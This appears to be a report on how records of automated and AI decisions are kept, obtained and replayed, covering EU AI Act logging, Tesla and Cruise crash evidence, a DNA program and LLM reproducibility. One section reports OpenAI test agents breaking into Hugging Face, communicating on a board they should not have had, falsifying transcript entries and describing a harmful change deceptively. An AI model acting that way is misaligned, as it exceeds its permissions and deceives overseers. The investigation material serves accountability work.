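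Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record for a loan model or an agent. An operator could log every system error but not the applicant's inputs, and it would be hard to say in advance whether that broke the rule.

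Two further articles deal with keeping the logs. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, covers *providers*, broadly the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers *deployers*, the organisations that use it. Both must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Regulated financial institutions keep them as part of the documentation that financial services law requires, so a bank's retention period may depend on that law.

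The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for an investigation. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January and came to light in August. By then, an operator that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the evidence.

None of these three duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act that summer to postpone them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product-safety law. In the amending regulation, the EU attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

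The amended Act also largely exempts older systems. If a private lender lawfully puts a scoring model into service before December 2027 and makes no significant change to its design afterwards, the logging duties may never apply to it. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Commission's AI Office can now order operators under its supervision to retain data it needs to check compliance, but this cannot recover data that was never recorded or has already been deleted.

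The technical standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that both were still unfinished: ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, had reached its final draft, and its European companion, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment.

According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the European draft covers how to implement logging and how to use risk management to choose which events to record. This approach suits systems as different as a loan model and a surgical robot, but an operator who never considered postcodes a risk might not log what an applicant later needs to reconstruct the decision. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a non-binding interim guide to record-keeping.

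### Privacy and storage

The more complete a record is, the more harm it can do if it leaks. A full log of loan decisions contains people's incomes and debts. An agent's transcripts may contain emails from people who never agreed to deal with an agent. OpenClaw's configuration files can hold working passwords and access keys, so if the evidence is copied carelessly, someone who gets the copy could take over the accounts they unlock.

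Articles 19 and 26 both make the six-month minimum subject to data protection law, which generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. This seems to conflict with keeping a log that nobody can edit. The usual solution is to keep the personal data outside the chain and store in the chain only a hash of the data combined with a secret random number. The operator can later destroy the data and the random number, and the chain can still be verified. Lawyers disagree about whether the remaining hash counts as personal data. An investigator who arrives after the deletion can confirm that a decision took place but can't re-run it.

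A scoring model's records take up little storage. At 20 kilobytes per application, records for a million applications would fit in 20 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. An agent can produce far more data. If it calls its model 500 times in one task, with 800 kilobytes of input text each time, saving every input in full takes 400 megabytes. But each input mostly repeats the one before, so software can store each passage once and refer to it afterwards by its hash, which might reduce the total to a few megabytes.

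The assembled context is a good candidate for logging because it takes little storage and is almost impossible to recover later. The contents of the chips' memory are so bulky and short-lived that few operators could justify saving them. Old model versions fall between the two. A bank's scoring model may be a small file, but a large language model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and a lender that rents one has no copy to keep.

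## How outsiders get hold of records the operator controls

The operator usually decides who sees its records, so even a complete log may be unavailable to the person it concerns. Outsiders have obtained such records by recovering them from a device, going through a regulator, using a legal right of access, and accepting an invitation from the operator.

### Recovering data from the device

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

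The lawyers suing Tesla wanted a file known inside the company as the collision snapshot. According to The Spokesman-Review, it showed what the car's cameras had detected before the crash, including Benavides. Tesla said it could not find the data. A Florida Highway Patrol investigator had taken the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted.

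In 2024 the lawyers got the computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them. They then turned to greentheonly, a hacker known online for recovering data from wrecked Teslas. FlowingData (2025), quoting the Washington Post, reports that within minutes of plugging in a forensic copy of the Autopilot unit's contents, he found data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

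Examiners can recover deleted records because deleting a file usually removes only its entry in an index. The contents stay in storage until the device overwrites them. An examiner keeps the device off any network, copies all of its storage, including the areas marked as free, and hashes the copy so that others can confirm nobody has changed it. The examiner then works only on the copy.

Electrek (2025) used the trial transcript to work out what the car did with the crash data. Within about three minutes of the crash, the car packed video and other sensor data into one file, sent it to Tesla's server and deleted the local copy. On the Autopilot computer, Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' accident-reconstruction expert, found the file's name, its location on Tesla's server and its checksum, a fingerprint like the hashes in the previous section. Accounts differ on whether the complete file was still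 there too. With the name and location, the plaintiffs could ask Tesla for that specific file, and they could use the checksum to verify that what they received was what the car had sent.

These traces show that Tesla's server received the file, but not what Tesla's staff knew when they denied having it. Electrek calls the company's conduct deception, while a lawyer for Tesla told the Washington Post that the company had been clumsy and hadn't realised it had the data. The deletion in the car doesn't settle what they knew, because Autopilot units routinely uploaded crash data and then marked the local copy for deletion, as PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* notes. Bolado (2025), in *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial*, reports that jurors also watched a deposition in which a Tesla software engineer could not explain how the data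 had been permanently deleted or moved.

The data made it hard to argue that the cameras had missed Benavides, but it didn't show why the car failed to stop. Tesla argued that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In September 2026 the plaintiffs urged the court to uphold the verdict, saying the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla maintains that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, and in November it was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash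 Verdict*).

The plaintiffs were lucky that a police force had stored the computers for five years. If someone had switched on the Autopilot unit near a network, it might have overwritten the remaining data. Physical recovery also works only when the decision leaves data in something an outsider can lawfully hold. A lender's scoring model runs on the lender's or its vendor's servers, so a refused applicant has no device to examine.

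### What a regulator can demand

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise said publicly that its car had "braked aggressively to minimize the impact". After stopping, the car had started moving again with the woman underneath it, but the video Cruise showed journalists ended before that.

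Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with regulators. The firm reviewed more than 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the video and the vehicle's data. Their findings, published in January 2024, went well beyond the company's first account.

| Question | Cruise's first public account | What Quinn Emanuel and Exponent found |
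|---|---|---|
| How much did the car slow before hitting her? | It braked aggressively | Very little; it was still doing almost 19 miles an hour |
| What happened after it stopped? | Nothing said | It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour |
| Why did it move again? | Nothing said | The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to pull over |
| Who at Cruise knew? | Nothing said | More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials on 3 October, the day after the crash |

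The full video was enough to establish the dragging. Explaining it took the vehicle's data, because the misclassification happened inside the software.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, met Cruise on 3 October. The DMV later said the footage it saw ended at the first stop, and that it heard about the dragging from another government agency. It asked for the rest of the footage, received it on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise insisted it had shown the DMV the whole video. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had meant the video to show officials what happened and had not mentioned the dragging aloud, and that in some meetings a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the video clearly.

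Federal rules also required Cruise to file written crash reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Its first two reports left out the dragging, and in September 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Two months later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay another $500,000.

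That admission fits poorly with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise paid for the investigation, so the findings that damaged the company deserve more weight than the one that helped it.

A regulator can compel answers and punish false ones, which the Benavides family's lawyers could not do. But the DMV asked for the missing footage only after another agency had told it that something was missing. It would have been safer to demand everything the car recorded from a minute before the crash until someone switched the car off, so that Cruise could not choose where the record ended.

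### What a legal right of access provides

In the European Union, people can themselves demand a copy of their personal data under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation. When a fully automated decision significantly affects them, they can also demand the "meaningful information about the logic involved" mentioned in the first section. The EU Court of Justice explained what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

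A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information CK obtained from Dun & Bradstreet suggested good credit. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, and a federal court agreed that it had not done so properly. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce that ruling, and an administrative court in Vienna referred the dispute to the EU court.

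The judges held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It might be enough to tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result. If the loan applicant lived in the EU, her lender might tell her that doubling her income would have raised her score from 571 to 588, and that a postcode across the river would have raised it to 624.

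Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. Under the judgment, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

The explanation is still the lender's own account. The judgment forbids a lender from describing a substitute for the model it used, but an applicant who received such a description could not tell. The copy of her personal data is better evidence. It should include the details the lender used and the score it gave her, so she could discover if someone else's debts had got into her file. In *Pankki S*, a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the same court held that people can also learn when and why staff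 looked at their data, but usually not which employees did.

None of this gives CK the model, its code or the related logs. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had thought CK should receive the formula and the value assigned to each factor, which would be enough to redo the calculation. An authority or court that receives the protected material could test the explanation against the model itself, but the judgment doesn't require it to.

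The right to an explanation of the logic also may not apply if a clerk genuinely reviews each refusal and can change it, because the decision may not count as fully automated. The applicant might then get only the copy of her data. People can learn more from access requests when many pool what they receive, as drivers for ride-hailing platforms have done.

### Investigators who come by invitation

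In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit. The researchers had no legal right to the records, so they negotiated for access.

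The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal what they did. One of the seven was added at OpenAI's request. The agreement excluded whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI set the dates it covered, 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that related activity began in May and continued after 13 July.

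The researchers could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express. They could not run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI told them it had closed the model to its own researchers too.

They initially had two days on site. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts that it had selected, and about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. It had found these by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a set is useful for studying how the attack worked, but a poor guide to everything else. For example, an estimate based on it of the share of agents that joined in would be near 100 per cent, whatever the true share was.

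The researchers estimated how much of the activity their transcripts missed. The agents had been communicating through a message board they were not supposed to have, and OpenAI had given the researchers a copy of its contents. The researchers drew 100 messages at random and found 15 about the attack, but could trace only three of those to an agent whose transcript they held. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 attack messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

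The researchers had told OpenAI that their report would have to state this limitation. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month. On the last visit, OpenAI added about 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The researchers already had some of these, and the new total was about 1,300 transcripts, alongside more than 70,000 messages and files.

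This time the researchers found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and a probable author for six more. If the transcripts had covered only 95 per cent of the messages, a sample of 100 would have at most one untraced message about 4 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the transcripts left out little of what was posted on this board in this period. The test is much weaker evidence about messages sent elsewhere, and the researchers did find signs of some.

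The extra data changed their conclusions. They didn't discover the falsified transcript entries mentioned in the previous section until the last visit. They also learned that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have published a much less accurate account.

The researchers filled some gaps themselves. The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so they estimated the times from moments when an agent had happened to check the clock. To test the method, they hid known times and tried to predict them. The typical error was 12 seconds, though one estimate was about nine hours out where clock readings were scarce. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, which gave the researchers a separate check.

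### Analysts that believed what they read

Many of the transcripts were millions of *tokens* long (tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process). The three researchers could not read them in six days, so they handed most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using free credits worth about $400,000. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the researchers had time to check only some of them.

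The analysts made ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were investigating, and Wijk called the analysis "very credulous". In one case, an agent described a harmful change to a Hugging Face project in innocent-sounding terms, and the analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive. The researchers had a second analyst review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change.

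The agents' reasoning is their own account of what they did, but the analysts tended to treat it as an explanation of the facts. To avoid this, an investigator could have one analyst work out what happened from the tool calls alone before another reads the reasoning. Using a model from a different developer would also help, since GPT-5.6 Sol itself powered about 5 per cent of the agents involved. METR noticed no instance of GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately misleading them, but could not rule it out.

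### Whether the investigation was independent

The researchers could describe the scope and general terms of the agreement, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. OpenAI limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private version, and suggested changes to structure, emphasis and tone. METR took no payment apart from the credits. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

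Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that a company with a great deal at stake chose both the investigators and what they could see. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, said the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and thought the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that outsiders inspect nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also have intellectual property to protect.

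METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies and had worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future. It said these concerns had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but that it stood by its conclusions. It also praised OpenAI for bringing outsiders in early and sharing more data when they asked. Cotra has argued that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies volunteering for outside investigations.

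The critics are right about the scope, but their objections do less to weaken the researchers' findings within it. The researchers tested whether their data was complete, said where it wasn't, and reported conduct that was embarrassing for OpenAI. But the absence of a finding about events after 13 July is no evidence about those events.

### What air-accident investigators can do

A day before signing its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how such investigations should work. It wanted companies to log incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* sets out the access those researchers would need. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that experts have called for a new federal investigative agency,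 to do what the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) already does for air accidents in the United States.

| | OpenAI's invitation | METR's proposal | NTSB air-accident investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Seven agreed questions, within dates OpenAI chose | The full extent of the misbehaviour, its causes in training, and whether the fixes would work | Anything that bears on the probable cause |
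| Records | Data OpenAI agreed to supply | Complete transcripts, and searches of the training data | Whatever the board demands, by subpoena if necessary |
| People | Nine researchers, in some depth | Interviews with staff | Witnesses, whom it can compel to testify |
| Testing the system | No access to the main model | Running every model involved, and ideally retraining with some data removed | Examining and testing the wreckage |

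METR's proposal goes further than its work at OpenAI on almost every point, but a company could still refuse. An airline can't refuse the NTSB, and federal rules require it to preserve the wreckage and relevant records until the board takes custody of them.

The NTSB relies on the aircraft's manufacturer and the airline to help gather facts, because they know the aircraft best, but it keeps them out of the analysis and decides the probable cause itself. An AI investigator could divide the work the same way. OpenAI's engineers would still explain how a dataset was made, as they did for METR, but they would have no say in the wording of the conclusions.

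Even investigators with legal powers can't obtain a record that nobody made. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in January 2024, the NTSB asked Boeing for the paperwork on the panel's earlier removal at the factory. Boeing said it could find none, and it had already recorded over the security video.

Later invitations have offered broader access in some respects. Anthropic has agreed to give METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, to investigate the four incidents described in the previous section. METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic has also named the consultancy Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", a reviewer who works inside the company with access like an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for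 that work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture.

OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November 2026, including METR. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. Another assessor, Apollo Research, will spend four months inside the company. OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to, and may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

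## Running the decision again from the record

An investigator who has the records can run the decision again, much as auditors reperform a company's procedure. A *replay* runs the same version of the system on the recorded inputs. Conventional software should then return exactly the output in the log. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the inputs, the code or the log.

### New York's DNA program

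In 2011 New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, whose laboratory analyses crime-scene DNA, started using its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). Analysts used it on mixtures of DNA, such as the traces on a gun that several people had handled. FST compared two hypotheses by calculating a *likelihood ratio*,

LR = Pr(*E* | *H*₁) ÷ Pr(*E* | *H*₂),

where *E* is the laboratory's data, *H*₁ is the hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the mixture, and *H*₂ is the hypothesis that an unknown person did instead. The program worked out a ratio at each of 15 places in the genome, called *loci*, and multiplied them together. The laboratory described a ratio between 100 and 1,000 as "strong" support for *H*₁, and anything higher as "very strong".

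For years the laboratory refused to let defendants' experts see FST's code. Clinton Hughes, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society, recruited student interns to build a program that did the calculations the laboratory said FST did. His colleague Torres recalls that they ran it on data from the laboratory's validation study. It often gave the same answers as FST, but when it didn't, they couldn't tell whether the mistake was theirs or the laboratory's.

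In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory to give the code to the defence in a gun case. Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist working for the defence, found a function that did not appear in the laboratory's publications or sworn testimony. At each locus, the function added up the frequencies of the DNA variants in the sample. If the total reached 97 per cent in any of four reference populations, FST left that locus out of the calculation. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that a court order kept the details secret until October 2017, when the judge lifted it at a news organisation's request. By then the laboratory had used FST in about 1,350 cases.

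Leaving out one locus can change the reported strength of the evidence. Suppose 14 loci give a combined ratio of 5,000, and the fifteenth gives 0.1 because it points away from the suspect. The ratio for all 15 is 500, or "strong" support, but a laboratory that left out the fifteenth would report 5,000, or "very strong" support. If the dropped locus had pointed towards the suspect, leaving it out would have helped the defence.

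Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, measured the effect by running the published code with the function switched on and then off. They used the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's validation study, whose contributors were known. The function removed at least one locus in 104 of them, or 23.7 per cent. In 1,245 comparisons with true contributors, it changed the verbal label 36 times. They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed, in 28,000 comparisons. The label changed in about 0.4 per cent of these, and five results changed to wrongly support the suspect's presence.

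Matthews and colleagues' table of labels doesn't support their conclusion that the function skewed results towards implicating innocent people. Five results also moved the other way, so each version wrongly implicated someone 23 times. Of all the label changes for non-contributors, 43 were towards inclusion and 73 towards exclusion. They base their conclusion on plots of the ratios for all four reference populations, whereas the labels use only the lowest of the four ratios.

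The laboratory's explanation came out in stages. In a 2017 affidavit, its assistant director said that the change "did not affect the methodology" and that the laboratory therefore had not needed to tell the state commission that approved FST. Chun (2023), ruling in *People v Burrus* on whether a murder jury could hear FST evidence, recounts what happened. The day after FST went into service, it returned a negative likelihood ratio, which is mathematically impossible. A programmer making unrelated changes had accidentally deleted a few words from a line of code. The laboratory restored the line and added the 97 per cent rule to stop negative ratios recurring. It then re-ran some of the validation samples and tested 1,246 profiles of non-contributors, but did not repeat the full validation study.

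Two prosecution experts, John Buckleton and James Curran, testified that comments in the code openly explained the function and that it affected both sides about equally. They had helped write Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues (2019), *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool*, which Curran cited in FST's defence. Matthews's co-authors included Adams and two defence lawyers, one of them Hughes, who represented the defendant in *Burrus*. Judge Chun admitted the evidence and left the criticisms for the jury to weigh. Another New York judge, Mark Dwyer, had repeatedly excluded FST results.

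The re-runs make the laboratory's statement about methodology hard to defend, because a rule that removes data from nearly a quarter of the test mixtures is part of the method. They give much weaker support to the charge that the rule worked against defendants. Neither finding shows whether the rule affected the evidence in an individual conviction. An expert would need to test that by running the defendant's own sample with the function on and off, which anyone with the laboratory's data can now do. But the laboratory never released the version the state had approved, and switching off one function only approximates it.

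A New Jersey prosecutor, Elson, argued in a brief that testing, not reading the code, had revealed FST's problems. But the negative ratio was discovered when the laboratory was already using FST on real cases. Hughes's tests showed differences without the code, but nobody outside the laboratory could explain them until Adams read it.

### When the record is enough by itself

An expert needs the program as well as the data to repeat an FST calculation, but an auditor needs only the record to repeat a decision made by the software tested in *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026). This software chooses which of several services should carry out an AI agent's task. For each decision, it stores the candidates, whether each one passed the operator's rules, the scores and the final choice. Chernov repeated ten stored decisions by picking the top-ranked candidate that had passed, and all ten results matched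 the recorded choices.

The test was easy because the decisions seem to come from ten pairs of options, one that complied with a rule and one that didn't, which left only one candidate after the rule check. The re-derivation also uses the stored result of each check without verifying it, so if a faulty check had rejected the wrong candidate, the wrong choice would still have matched the record. Chernov's prototype doesn't store the conditions surrounding the decision, and it records rule versions only in the text of a violation message.

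A lender could do the same for the last step of its loan decision. If the log shows a score of 571 and a pass mark of 600, anyone can work out that the result should be a refusal. Recomputing the score itself is harder. If it comes from a table of points, the lender can store the table in the record, and a clerk can add up the points by hand. A neural network's rule is its weights, which may be billions of numbers, and the exact result can depend on the software and chips used to run it. An investigator needs all of these to replay the decision, however detailed the log is.

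### Why a language model's output changes

Sampling is the most obvious reason that two runs of a language model differ. The operator can set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Or the operator can keep the randomness and log the seed. Either method should in theory allow an exact replay, but in practice the probabilities themselves change slightly from run to run.

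Chips keep only a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 still gives 1,230. If the chip adds the two 4s first, the sum becomes 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an example in which eight numbers that should total zero produced 102 different totals when a computer added them in random orders.

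The order varies because a server handles requests from many customers together, in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. An applicant's result can therefore depend on how busy the server was. Many engineers had thought the order varied because a chip's parallel processors finish at unpredictable times. The company, which develops AI models, showed that this was mostly wrong by running the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and getting identical results.

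These rounding differences are usually tiny and matter only when two possible next tokens are almost equally probable. They would not change a one-word answer with a 70 per cent probability. But when a model writes several pages of reasoning before deciding, there are many near-ties, and once one token differs, everything after it can differ too.

Thinking Machines Lab tested how often this happens by sending the same prompt to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. According to *The Unseen Variable*, the standard software produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". When the engineers replaced the routines that add up numbers with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

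*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the fix increased running time by about 61.5 per cent, and by 34 per cent after the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, improved it. The slowdown can be greater on heavily used servers. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request for repeatable output could cut the speed of the other requests in its batch by 56 per cent, and suggests this may be why operators mostly use such modes for debugging and verification.

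Engineers have since found faster methods. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, noticed that most standard routines give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays fixed. Their system processes each prompt by itself, then pads the batch with dummy entries to keep its size fixed while the model writes. One step of writing took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with the order-fixing routines and 32.6 with their system. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch size and uses standard routines. *Vosti* (2026) formally verifies, under stated assumptions, that a server's code gives repeatable results.

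None of these methods helps much if the operator wasn't using one when it made the decision. An investigator who turns on a repeatable mode afterwards will get the same answer every time, but it may not be the answer the applicant got. Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only on the same type of hardware, with the same software and the same division of work between chips. The operator would have to record these details too, and the investigator would have to find matching machines.

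### Changes around the model

A lender that rents a language model may not be able to run the same model again. The provider can update it without notice, or route requests for one model name to different models. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list both among the obstacles to reproducing an AI system's behaviour, along with document stores whose contents change. If the provider allows it, the lender can reduce the problem by requesting a fixed, dated version of the model and logging which version produced each response.

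The investigator should feed in the recorded text of retrieved documents instead of searching again, and the recorded results of an agent's tool calls instead of running the tools again. If the original agent checked how much disk space was left, for example, running the tool again would give today's figure. Running dangerous commands again could also repeat any damage they did.

This works until the replayed agent does something the original didn't. If it tries to open a file that the original never opened, the log won't contain the file's contents. The investigator can avoid this by replaying one step at a time. For each step, they give the model everything the original had received by then and compare its next action with the recorded one. If the agent deleted a database, for example, they could run just the step before the deletion many times and count how often the model chooses to delete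 it.

### What repeated runs can support

Suppose the lender uses a language model, and an investigator runs one refused applicant's file 200 times with the original settings. The table gives three possible results and the range of refusal rates each supports.

| Re-runs that refuse | Estimated refusal rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0 per cent | Up to about 1.5 per cent |
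| 12 of 200 | 6 per cent | About 3.5 to 10 per cent |
| 200 of 200 | 100 per cent | At least about 98.5 per cent |

If 12 of the 200 re-runs end in refusal, the logged refusal is believable, because the system sometimes refuses this file. But the file alone doesn't explain the outcome, since the same system would approve it about 94 times in 100. She was unlucky, and a letter that gives only "income too low" as the reason leaves that out. The result also doesn't prove that the log is genuine, because the re-runs would look the same if somebody at the lender had changed an approval to a refusal.

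If no run ends in refusal, the system may refuse this file very rarely and have happened to do so that day, or something may have differed from the investigator's set-up, such as the model version, the text it received or a clerk's decision. Suppose the investigator thinks that such a difference affects one application in ten, and that an affected application has a 50 per cent chance of refusal. Given that the applicant was refused, the probability of a difference is then at least 79 per cent (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.9 × 0.015)).

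That figure depends heavily on the starting assumption. If only one application in 1,000 is affected, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 3 per cent. A lender that handles 10,000 files with a 1 per cent chance of refusal each will refuse about 100 of them by chance, and those are the people likely to complain. Two hundred approvals are therefore a good reason to look for a different version or an override, but they don't prove there was one.

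If all 200 runs end in refusal, chance played little or no part, and the investigator can concentrate on what in the file or the model led to the refusal. One way to do this is to change the postcode and see how much the refusal rate changes, as the next section describes.

The investigator has to keep the original temperature. At temperature zero, all 200 runs might end in approval because approval is the more probable answer, even if the lender's settings would produce a refusal three times in ten. The runs should also be independent, so the investigator shouldn't let the software reuse saved answers or show the model its earlier decisions.

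### Showing that the re-run model is the one that decided

A lender could hand over the wrong model by mistake or on purpose. If it is a conventional scoring model, the investigator can easily check it by running it on every application from the month of the refusal, not just the disputed one. If the log holds 10,398 decisions and the model reproduces every score, it is almost certainly equivalent to the one that produced them. A dishonest lender could pass this check with a substitute model only by recalculating the whole log, which outside timestamps make much harder.

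Language models need a check that tolerates some variation. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin described one in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends the same prompts to a commercial service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether responses from the two sources differ more than responses from the same source do. With about ten responses per prompt, the test had a median 77 per cent chance of detecting changes such as *quantisation* (storing the weights less precisely to save money). Of the 31 commercial services offering Llama models that the researchers tested in summer 2024, 11 gave responses that did not match those produced by the weights Meta had published.

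That test needs no help from the provider, but it covers only the service as it is today, so it can't show which model answered an applicant in March. A provider that recognised the test could also send the test requests to the right model and all others to a cheaper one.

TOPLOC, which the AI company Prime Intellect introduced in January 2025, records evidence at the time of the decision. For every 32 tokens the model writes, the operator's software takes the 128 largest internal values from the model's last layer and packs them into a short code. Later, an investigator who has the model's weights can run the finished text through the model and compare the new values with the stored ones. The comparison allows for small rounding differences, so it doesn't need an exact replay. The check is much faster than the original run because the model can process finished text all at once instead of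 token by token. In Prime Intellect's tests, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

TOPLOC checks the model's computation but not how the software picked each token from the resulting probabilities. *DiFR* (Adam Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) also checks that choice. The operator logs the random seed. For each token in the recorded text, the investigator recalculates the probabilities and uses the seed to work out which token the software should have picked. Rounding causes a few mismatches, but a different model causes many more. With 300 tokens of output, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model quantised to four bits per weight from the original.

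A single word such as "refuse" contains too little information for this test, so the investigator would also need the chain of thought or the text of many decisions by the same system. The operator also must not be able to choose the seed. If a model refuses a file 6 per cent of the time, a lender that wanted a refusal could try seeds until one produced it, which would take about 17 attempts on average. The check would then pass, because the recorded seed does produce a refusal.

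Both methods require the investigator to have the model's weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, like the one described earlier for explanations, the lender can prove that the weights it committed to gave this output for this input without revealing them. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues extended the technique to large language models with zkLLM, which proves each layer's arithmetic in turn.

| Method | What the operator must save or produce | Cost | Size of model |
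|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Equality Testing* | Nothing | About 10 responses per prompt from each source | Up to 70 billion parameters |
| TOPLOC | A short code for every 32 tokens | 258 bytes per code, plus a fast re-check | 8 to 10 billion in the first tests; 32 billion in later use |
| *DiFR* | The full text and the random seed | Almost nothing for the operator; a fast re-check for the investigator | Up to 30 billion |
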